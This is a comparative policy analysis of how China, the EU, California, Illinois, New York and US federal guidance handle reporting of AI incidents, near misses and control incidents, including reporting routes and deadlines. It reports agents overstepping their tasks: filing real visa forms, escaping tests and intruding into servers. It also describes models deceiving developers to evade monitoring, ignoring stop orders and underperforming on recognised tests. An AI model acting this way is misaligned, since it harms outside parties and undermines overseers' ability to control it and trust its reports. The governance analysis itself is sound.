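The triggers described so far depend on harm or, in China, also on what a model writes. They mostly miss cases in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions without causing harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such case from Anthropic's tests. A model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department received 20 incomplete applications, processed none of them, and reported no compromise of its systems. An agent with the same fault and access to bank accounts or hospital records could do serious damage, so a regulator has reason to want reports of harmless cases before a harmful one occurs.

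### The federal definitions of October 2026

The most direct official definitions of such events are in the guidance by NIST, the NSA and CISA. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions it was not instructed to take, and these compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. Such an incident can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use. The definition does not require harm, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

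The policies can be implicit, which makes the definition broad. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. The user had probably never told the agent not to buy anything, but the request implied that limit. Only the word "significant" excludes such trivial cases. The agencies do not define it, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so a company that follows the guidance has to decide for itself what counts as significant.

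A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If an agent tries to connect to an outside server and a firewall blocks it, the event is at most a near miss because the controls held. If the agent gets through and finds nothing of interest, it is a control incident, although the practical result is the same. The definition of a cybersecurity incident in US federal law, which the agencies quote, already takes a similar approach by including events that "imminently" jeopardise information or threaten to violate security policies. By contrast, NIST slides on AI incident response use a working definition that requires an AI system to have caused harm, so the October guidance goes further than some of NIST's own material.

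The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. But a control incident may involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments. The distinction matters for reporting because existing law mostly focuses on the target. The visa applications damaged no system, so a rule on cybersecurity incidents would probably not have covered them.

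An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection), or has built a secret trigger into the model, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for research, since a model that follows an attacker's commands needs different fixes from one that exceeds its task without being told to. The definition is harder to apply in the first hours after an event, when the company knows only that an agent has done something strange. A mandatory rule using this definition would need to let companies report an incident before they have established its cause.

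The agencies wrote this voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. According to Hoefer, the White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but no federal statute requires them to.

California's SB 53 could give such guidance legal force. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, may designate a federal guidance document if its reporting standards are roughly as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it breaks state law if it does not. It is unclear whether the October guidance would qualify, because the agencies wrote it for control incidents rather than California's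 list of critical safety incidents.

### California's provisions on control and deception

SB 53 has two provisions that deal directly with models that escape control or deceive their developers (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). One covers the "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the term covers an agent that exceeds its task but stops when an engineer disconnects it. For now this rarely matters, because almost no known case involved a death or injury, which the provision requires. For example, it would not apply to an agent that broke into a hundred companies unless someone was physically harmed as a result.

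The provision on deception requires no injury, but an event has to meet five conditions:

- the model uses deceptive techniques, so open disobedience is not enough;
- it uses them against its developer, rather than a customer or an outside tester;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it;
- the manner of the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

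The condition about evaluations excludes only deception during tests designed to provoke it. Deception of the developer during a test of a model's hacking skills still counts, because that test has a different purpose. This matters because many of the known escapes of 2026 happened during tests.

The condition about catastrophic risk excludes much more, because the law sets very high thresholds for casualties and damage. Suppose a coding agent at a large developer switches off a logging tool that slows its work, then gives the engineers a false account of what it did. The agent has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but the developer might reasonably conclude that the risk of a catastrophe has not materially increased. It would then not have to report the episode, and the state would have little chance to check that judgement because it would not know the episode had happened.

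The legislature had a reason to write the provision narrowly, since an emergency office does not need a notice each time a model misleads an engineer about a minor matter. Still, the events of 2026 suggest that the threshold is too high. California officials said that the July intrusion at Hugging Face was not reportable, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois essentially share.

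The state may still learn something from developers' risk assessments. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and their safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But the summaries describe what a company thinks could happen, and the law does not require them to list actual events. SB 53 also provides for a yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so a broader reporting trigger would need a separate initiative in the legislature.

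### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to pay more attention to loss of control, though mostly before anything goes wrong. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, signatories must assess and manage this risk, along with the risks of cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code's narrower reporting commitment covers only serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must look for such incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other developers a clear way to report them. A provider that does this will probably also discover control incidents, but it must report only those that count as serious to the AI Office.

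Some control incidents do count under the Code, because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. This category includes copying model weights out of the developer's systems, whether a thief or the model itself does it, and would normally include an agent breaking into another company's servers. A signatory therefore has to report stolen weights even if nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The European approach is better on this point, because a thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards and cause harm months later, when a warning is much less useful.

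The legal basis for this is uncertain. Fischer and Presta point out that cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, and that the Commission's guidelines, which do include them, are not binding. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report an intrusion that injured nobody, infringed no rights and damaged no property. The AI Office appears to take a broader view, since it judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation.

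The reporting commitment does not cover other control incidents. The visa applications would probably not have been reportable, because the model did not breach security or cause any of the listed harms. Near misses are not reportable either, since the commitment applies only once a serious incident has occurred. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 of the Act to all types of incidents. That would require an amendment, and it would help only partly, because Article 73 does not cover the general-purpose models behind most capable agents.

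### China's framework and its rules

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists unexpected behaviour among the safety risks of models. To finish a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get around safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators or refuse a user's orders. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour cites reported cases in which models kept working after being ordered to stop, or deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. In other reported cases, models left an isolated test environment and intruded into real systems to improve their scores, which matches the American incidents of the summer. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety tests less reliable.

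The framework treats cyberattacks started by agents as a separate risk. An agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a system, carry out the attack by itself and, in serious cases, cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. This resembles the US concept of a control incident because it doesn't require a human attacker. TC260 also calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but the framework does not require anyone to report these events.

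The binding Measures of 2025 cover an agent's intrusion if the damage reaches one of their thresholds, so the duty to report depends mostly on the harm to the target rather than the source of the intrusion. If an agent escaped from a test, looked around another company's servers and left without doing damage, the Measures would probably not require a report.

TC260's emergency guide of September 2025 leaves out loss of control, even though it covers generative AI specifically. The nearest category is "abnormal behaviour" in the guide's parent standard. A provider could perhaps file a runaway agent under that category, but the standard dates from 2023 and classifies network events, not a model's decisions.

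Newer Chinese documents deal with agents directly. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued opinions on the use and development of agents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts these opinions among China's targeted rules, but opinions of this type set policy for ministries and industry and do not normally create binding duties for companies. Framework 3.0, which is voluntary, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. A clause on loss of control in one of the scholars' draft AI laws would not be binding either. A Chinese company whose agent exceeds its instructions, but causes no other damage and produces no unlawful content, appears to have no duty to tell the authorities.

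The table applies the four main texts to events that injure nobody.

| Event | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | China's Measures of 2025 | US federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves a test and breaks into another company's servers | Not reportable, unless it meets the deception test or causes a catastrophe | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable if the damage reaches a threshold | Control incident |
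| Agent files forms or sends messages to outsiders without instructions | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Control incident, if significant |
| Outsider steals model weights | Not reportable | Reportable | Depends on the data and the economic loss | Outside the definition, because an attacker acted |
| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Reportable only if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Not reportable without a breach or listed harm | Not reportable | Control incident, if significant |
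| Safeguard stops an agent just in time | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Control near miss |

### The argument over near misses

Few governments have a working system for near misses. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that drew on Chinese and foreign experts, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It found that only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the indicator combines the two, the share with a system for near misses is probably lower.

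Many researchers think reporting systems should cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but did not, though it notes that no definition had general support in July 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also includes near misses in its account of incident reporting. GovAI goes furthest and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in training, evaluation and internal use.

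They argue mainly that near misses happen more often than accidents and often have the same causes. A regulator that counts only deaths learns nothing from a year without any, even if the same safeguard failed forty times. According to Hoefer, near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident. Near misses also show which safeguards stopped the agent and which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. Knowing the latter could spare companies some useless precautions.

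Near misses can also reveal dangers that legislators did not anticipate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, argues that a reporting system can identify new sources of risk without regulators specifying the harms in advance. A statutory list of harms such as deaths, financial losses and network failures cannot do this very well, because few legislators would have thought to include a harm like unwanted visa applications.

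The most practical objection is that a small office could receive so many reports that it would easily overlook an important one. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. Blocked attempts would presumably be even more numerous, and Ziosi and co-authors expect such incidents to become more frequent as models improve.

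The California report responds that a legislature can target the reporting duty and require more documentation for more severe events. It adds that companies incur costs only when an event occurs, but this limits costs little if events occur every day. Graduated reporting is the better answer. A company could send a monthly count of blocked attempts by type, and a full account only when several safeguards failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests periodic reports on trends to oversight bodies. Someone still has to read these reports, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting information does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. Requiring near-miss reports without funding analysts will mostly increase the number of reports on file.

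Critics can also object that nobody knows exactly what counts as a near miss. Harm leaves evidence, but whether a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" is a matter of opinion, so two companies with identical logs could reach different conclusions. If the law threatens fines, a cautious company will report everything and a less cautious one almost nothing. Bloomberg Government reported a proposal to require reports of grave events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and make near-miss reports voluntary. A voluntary scheme can work with a vague definition because nobody is penalized for a wrong guess, but it also allows the companies with the most to hide to report nothing.

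One compromise would be to require reports when an agent has got past at least one safeguard and only a later safeguard or luck prevented harm. A company can usually establish this from its logs. Many of these cases would already be control incidents under the federal definitions, so a legislature could begin with those and leave reporting voluntary for attempts that the first safeguard blocked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still treats the proper scope of mandatory reporting as unsettled.

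Companies probably object most strongly to disclosing their weaknesses in a candid report. The report could show an attacker which safeguards fail, and Hoefer adds that it could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove what the company knew and when. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* finds that uncertainty about liability can already discourage comprehensive reporting. The problem is worse for near misses than for accidents, because there is no victim to complain and a company that doesn't report will usually face no consequences.

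The usual response is to offer companies confidentiality and some legal protection. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests liability protection or "good faith" credit with regulators for companies that disclose near misses, and GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which shield companies that report early and candidly. A reckless company could abuse such protection by filing a report to gain immunity. This risk is smaller if the law protects only the report itself, so that the authorities can still act on other evidence, and if protection excludes events that harmed someone.

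Reporting near misses could also penalise companies that monitor well. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to examine. A company whose monitors miss most of what its agents do will have few near misses to report and may look safer than a more careful competitor. No remedy is complete, but regulators can avoid ranking companies by their number of reports. GovAI also proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve, which would at least let investigators find out later what a company had overlooked.

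## Who must report, and to which authority

Chinese, EU and Californian law differ on who must report an incident and to whom. If diagnostic software fails in a Chinese hospital and the damage is large enough, the hospital must report to the authorities. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply to medical devices, a French hospital will have to alert the software's maker first. A Californian hospital has no duty to report under SB 53.

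### China

The Measures of 2025 send reports along three routes, depending on the type of network operator:

- A critical infrastructure operator reports to the government department that protects its sector and to the police.
- A central government body, or an institution under one, reports to its own cyberspace affairs office.
- Any other network operator reports to the CAC office of its province.

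In its English text, CBL Translations calls the authority that receives critical infrastructure reports "the cybersecurity agency". This more likely means the sector's own regulator, such as the energy or banking authority, though a reader could easily take it for the CAC. The consultancy Protiviti (2024) names the sector department and the police as recipients in its diagram of the 2023 draft.

After receiving a report from a critical infrastructure operator, the sector department must alert the national CAC and the national police ministry if the incident falls into one of the top two grades. A ministry's cyberspace office must report incidents in those grades to the national CAC, which informs other departments. Provincial CAC offices report to the national CAC and inform the relevant local departments. The translation sets no severity condition for the provincial reports, so the national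 CAC would hear of every reportable incident at an ordinary company, though the translator may have dropped a condition.

Most AI companies in China report to the provincial office of the CAC. A chatbot company in Hangzhou, for example, would report a large data leak to the Zhejiang office. It may also have to follow its industry regulator's reporting rules, and it must go to the police immediately if it suspects a crime. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate rules.

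When the same company supplies software to a power grid, the grid operator has to report incidents, and it may depend on its suppliers to find out what went wrong. The Measures therefore require operators to have contracts that oblige anyone who provides cybersecurity or system maintenance to tell them about incidents and help with the report. The contractor does not have to notify the state on the operator's behalf. The requirement covers an AI vendor that maintains the grid's system. A vendor that only sells access to a model over the internet may not be covered, but it is itself a network operator and must report serious damage to its own service.

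The Measures also encourage organisations and individuals to report major incidents, and the CAC must accept reports through a hotline (12387), websites, email and fax. A security researcher or a customer can therefore alert the authorities when the operator has missed an incident or kept quiet about it.

Article 14 of China's interim measures on generative AI requires providers to report unlawful AI output to the "relevant competent departments" but doesn't name an office. In practice this usually means the CAC, but a fake medical advertisement or a financial fraud could equally concern another regulator.

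Since June 2026 the CAC's reporting centre has also had a channel for public complaints about AI. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations* (2026), it covers 14 types of violation, including poor labelling of AI-generated content, deepfakes that impersonate people, and unsafe training data. An English version of the announcement, gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"*, links the channel to a government campaign against the "chaos" of AI applications. The complaints come from the public and concern misconduct, so they do not replace a company's own incident report, but they can draw the CAC's attention to harmful output that a provider has missed or ignored.

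### European Union

Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires providers to report incidents to the AI Office in Brussels and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not explain when a national report is appropriate. An obvious case would be harm concentrated in one country, whose authorities could then protect other users.

Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems will instead report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, even if they are based elsewhere. A Dutch company whose recruitment software discriminates in Spain will report to a Spanish authority. If the software discriminates in five countries, the company may have to report to five authorities.

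The type of authority that receives the report depends on the sector. For AI systems that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, it is normally the national financial supervisor under Article 74. For AI systems used in law enforcement, migration and the courts, it is a data protection authority or a body with similar standing. The recipient must then inform the Commission of any serious incident and, if the incident infringed fundamental rights, also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission.

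In the Act, a company that uses a high-risk system under its own authority is a "deployer". Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. Informing the provider first makes sense because it may have sold the same system to hundreds of other customers and can warn them or switch off a faulty function. Police forces and other law enforcement deployers do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

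Other EU laws already require reports of many of the same events, so Article 73 narrows the reporting duty in two situations. Under the AI Act, providers of AI medical devices must report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring software, if another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on them. Likely examples are NIS2, which covers cybersecurity, and DORA, which covers digital resilience in finance.

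It can be hard to tell whether another law's reporting duty is "equivalent" to the AI Act's. DORA requires banks to report major computer failures, but a credit model can deny loans unfairly without any such failure. The bank would still have to report the unfair refusals under the AI Act, because the reduced duty still covers infringements of fundamental rights. A death or damage to property would be a harder case, because a provider could not safely assume that a law covering only technical disruption imposed an equivalent duty.

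Even with the reduced duty, one failure can require several reports. If an AI system at an energy company leaks customer data and disrupts supply, the company may have to notify a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority, while the system's provider notifies a market surveillance authority. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would submit its information once, and the portal would send it to the authorities each law names.

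The proposal belongs to a wider Digital Omnibus, separate from the regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and it appears not to have become law by early December 2026. Under the Commission's draft, the portal would take reports required by NIS2, DORA, the general privacy law and the EU's rules on digital identity and critical entities, but not those required by the AI Act. Unless the legislature adds them, the portal would simplify the energy company's work, but the AI provider would still have to file a separate report. Adding reports under Articles 55 and 73 would be a modest change with an obvious benefit, since companies would not have to spend the early hours of an incident working out which authority is responsible for what.

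### The American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, enacted 2025) classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

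SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, regardless of revenue. Only large frontier developers, which are defined partly by revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up with little revenue but enough investment to train a very large model would therefore have to report incidents.

The computing test therefore decides who reports, and its threshold is high. The AI Act, as adopted, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A model between the two thresholds can come under Article 55 in Europe without triggering any reporting duty in California. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models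 from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The office must provide a way for both developers and members of the public to submit reports. It must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The public channel could be important because, as GovAI observes, recent incidents came to light through independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that agents had breached, as well as through developers.

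The first alert may go to an authority other than California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They are not required to do so, so federal agencies may not receive the reports.

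Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's RAISE Act as amended. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will report to two offices at once, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires both offices to review these reports. The attorney general therefore learns of an incident without waiting for an emergency agency to decide that the law may have been broken.

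Under the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The December 2025 agreement with the governor provided for an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which will probably receive the reports instead. In 2027, a developer may therefore have to report a single incident to an emergency office in California, two offices in Illinois and a financial regulator in New York.

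### The federal process

The US has no federal channel yet for reporting AI incidents in general, though one would spare developers some of this. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad duty in US law to disclose dangerous model behaviour to the public either.

In October the White House task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a channel. Hoefer describes it as a process for AI laboratories to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at the same meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, which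 will cover model control and accountability, among other subjects.

Michael told Trump's AI task force on 12 November about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The members also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. A useful federal process would need reports from both groups, because AI developers know what their agents did and infrastructure companies, such as banks and power companies, know what happened to their own systems.

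By early December the administration appeared to have published no standard or form and named no office to receive reports. Its voluntary accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) does not provide these either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December for internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, but none for incident reports.

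Until a reporting channel exists, each company has to choose whom to tell. When Anthropic informed the government about its model's visa applications, the affected department was easy to identify. The choice is harder if an agent has entered the systems of several private companies, or if nobody outside the laboratory has been affected. Michael's position leaves open whether reports will go to the defence department, a civilian agency such as CISA, or the task force itself. CISA already works with private companies on cybersecurity, so it is a more natural recipient than the military for most incidents. Whichever office the administration chooses, companies can ignore the process unless Congress makes it compulsory or a state adopts it in place of its own rules.

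### Foreign, open-weight and internal models

The table shows whether the main reporting duty in each jurisdiction applies in four situations, assuming that the event itself meets the trigger.

| Situation | China's Measures | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | Covered if it operates or serves users through networks in China | Covered if it supplies the EU market | No exemption, but enforcement may be difficult |
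| Open-weight model that someone else runs | Whoever runs the service reports | Provider of the model reports if it has systemic risk; provider of a high-risk system reports for that system | Original developer reports once it discovers the incident |
| Model used only inside a laboratory | Covered if the damage to networks or data is large enough | Doubtful before release | Covered |
| Company that uses AI but did not build it | Covered | Must inform the provider and the authority, for high-risk systems only | Not covered |

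The EU has the most developed rules for foreign companies. The AI Act applies to providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and in some cases to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models normally need an authorised representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. However, Article 73 requires reports to go to the member state where the incident occurred, so if a European-made system injures someone in Morocco, no member state's authority is the obvious recipient.

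China's Measures apply to anyone who provides services through networks in China, but they are written for operators with a local presence. An ordinary operator reports to the CAC office of its province, so a foreign company without a Chinese office has no provincial office to report to. The authorities can also do little to such a company except block its service, which Article 20 of the interim measures on generative AI already allows for services that break the rules. This matters little for the leading American chatbots, because their developers do not officially offer them in mainland China.

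SB 53 defines a developer by the model it trained and does not require an office in California, so a Chinese company that trained a large enough model would fit the definition. A California court's ability to enforce the reporting duty would depend on the company's business in the state, and a company with no staff or assets there could probably ignore a penalty.

Open-weight models are harder to cover because anyone can download the published weights and run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what it does. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents that concern "its" frontier models, which on a plain reading includes copies in other hands. But the duty starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which may never happen. A company that downloads such a model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not become a frontier developer, because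 that status depends on the computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk, whose providers must report under Article 55. These providers, too, can't see how others use their models. For high-risk systems, Article 25 can shift the duty to the company closer to the harm. Anyone who builds a high-risk product on an open model, or puts their own name on an existing high-risk system, becomes its provider. China's approach handles open models best, because the company that runs the model as a service is the network operator and can see its own logs. It works less well when a criminal runs the model, since criminals won't report under any of the three systems.

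Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this gap more worrying than the summer's escapes from company tests. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, run locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be watching such a worm, so Matias and Zhang call for incident reporting that is independent of the large laboratories. Victims, security firms and internet providers would be better placed to notice such an attack, so public channels such as California's and China's matter more for open models than another duty on developers.

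When a model is used only inside a laboratory, outsiders can see almost nothing of it, while the developer can see everything. SB 53 expressly covers such models. A company can be a frontier developer before it has released a model or even finished training one, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

The AI Act is weaker here because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A provider could argue that an unreleased model's escape from a test is not reportable, even if the company's older models are on sale. The counter-argument is that Article 55 also requires providers to manage risks from the development of their most capable models, which is difficult to reconcile with a complete exemption for their tests. OpenAI's notice about Hugging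 Face concerned models under test, but it does not prove that the law required OpenAI to report. An amendment to Article 55 could settle the question by covering any incident that affects people or systems outside the laboratory.

Tests by outside evaluators also complicate who must report. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test run. Under SB 53, only the developer would have to report a critical safety incident in such a test, so the state might not learn of it unless the evaluator told the developer. Under Chinese law, the duty to report would depend on the networks involved, so the evaluator and each hacked company might have to report if the damage reached a threshold.

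Companies that use AI but did not build it are the largest group, and they often notice harm before the developer does. China covers them fully as network operators, though a bank or hospital may not know enough about the model to explain the failure. The EU's rule that deployers inform both the provider and the authority is better in principle, because the provider can find and fix the cause, but the rule covers only high-risk systems. A retailer whose shopping agent runs on a general-purpose model has no such duty under the Act, and SB 53 does not require it to tell anyone either. The simplest improvement in both the EU and California would be to require business users to notify the developer when an agent causes serious harm, so that the developer knows about the incident and can report it.

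## Deadlines and the contents of a report

Deadlines for a company's first report range from one hour, for operators of critical infrastructure in China, to 15 days, a limit that appears in both EU and Californian law. They are not fully comparable, because some run from when a company notices a problem and others only from when it understands what happened. The table lists these deadlines, along with the privacy and criminal rules that often apply to the same event.

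| Rule | Limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | | |
| Measures of 2025, critical infrastructure operator | 1 hour | Discovery or awareness |
| Measures, central government body | 2 hours | Discovery or awareness |
| Measures, any other network operator | 4 hours | Discovery or awareness |
| Measures, sector department to national CAC and police ministry (top two grades) | 30 minutes | Receipt of the operator's report |
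| Measures, provincial CAC office or ministry's cyberspace office to national CAC (top two grades) | 1 hour | Receipt of the operator's report |
| Industry rules, for example in finance | As little as 1 hour | Depends on the industry |
| Report to the police of a crime such as illegal intrusion | 24 hours | The incident |
| Security flaw in a network product | 2 days | Discovery of the flaw |
| **European Union** | | |
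| Article 73, critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | 2 days | Awareness of the incident |
| Article 73, death | 10 days | Awareness of the incident |
| Article 73, other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
| Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| Code of Practice, critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
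| Code of Practice, death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Code of Practice, other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 72 hours | Awareness of the data breach |
| **United States** | | |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk |
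| California data breach law, notice to residents | 30 days | Discovery of the breach |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | Probably between 72 hours and 15 days | Probably discovery or a similar test |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediately | Not specified; no statute behind it |

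### When the clock starts

China's Measures require an operator to grade an incident as soon as it discovers or becomes aware of it, and Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025) counts the hours to the reporting deadline from that moment. Huld (2025), in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, instead counts from when the incident occurred. That reading is almost certainly wrong, because a company that took a month to discover an intrusion would already be late in reporting it. LexBlog (2025) describes the awareness condition as a notable change from the 2023 draft, but would like the regulators to clarify what counts as awareness. The deadline might run from an engineer's suspicion, or only from a manager's confirmation.

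The operator has to grade the incident before the reporting deadline, so an ordinary company has four hours to work out how many people's data has leaked, compare the number with the annex and file a report. *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (李, 黄 and 赵, 2026), a note from the law firm Han Kun, recommends that companies count their records and agree on how to estimate losses before an incident occurs. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* adds that thorough audit logs can support the grade and later serve as evidence of compliance.

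Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Even if it is still looking for the cause, the provider must report within a set period after becoming aware of the incident, normally 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Recruitment software that discriminates in five countries could therefore come under the two-day limit, while the same fault in one country would normally come under the 15-day limit.

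Under the article, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which could cause disputes. If a hospital waits two weeks before telling the maker of its software about an injury, the maker might have only a day left to report it. The more sensible reading is that the hospital's awareness counts only when the hospital has to file the report itself, but the text is ambiguous.

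The Code of Practice keeps the limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for the most capable general-purpose models and adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model played a part. This suits developers several companies removed from the harm. If a signatory read about a death in a newspaper and learned three weeks later that the victim's app ran on its model, the 10 days would run from the later date. Companies that have not signed the Code have only the Act's phrase "without undue delay" as a guide.

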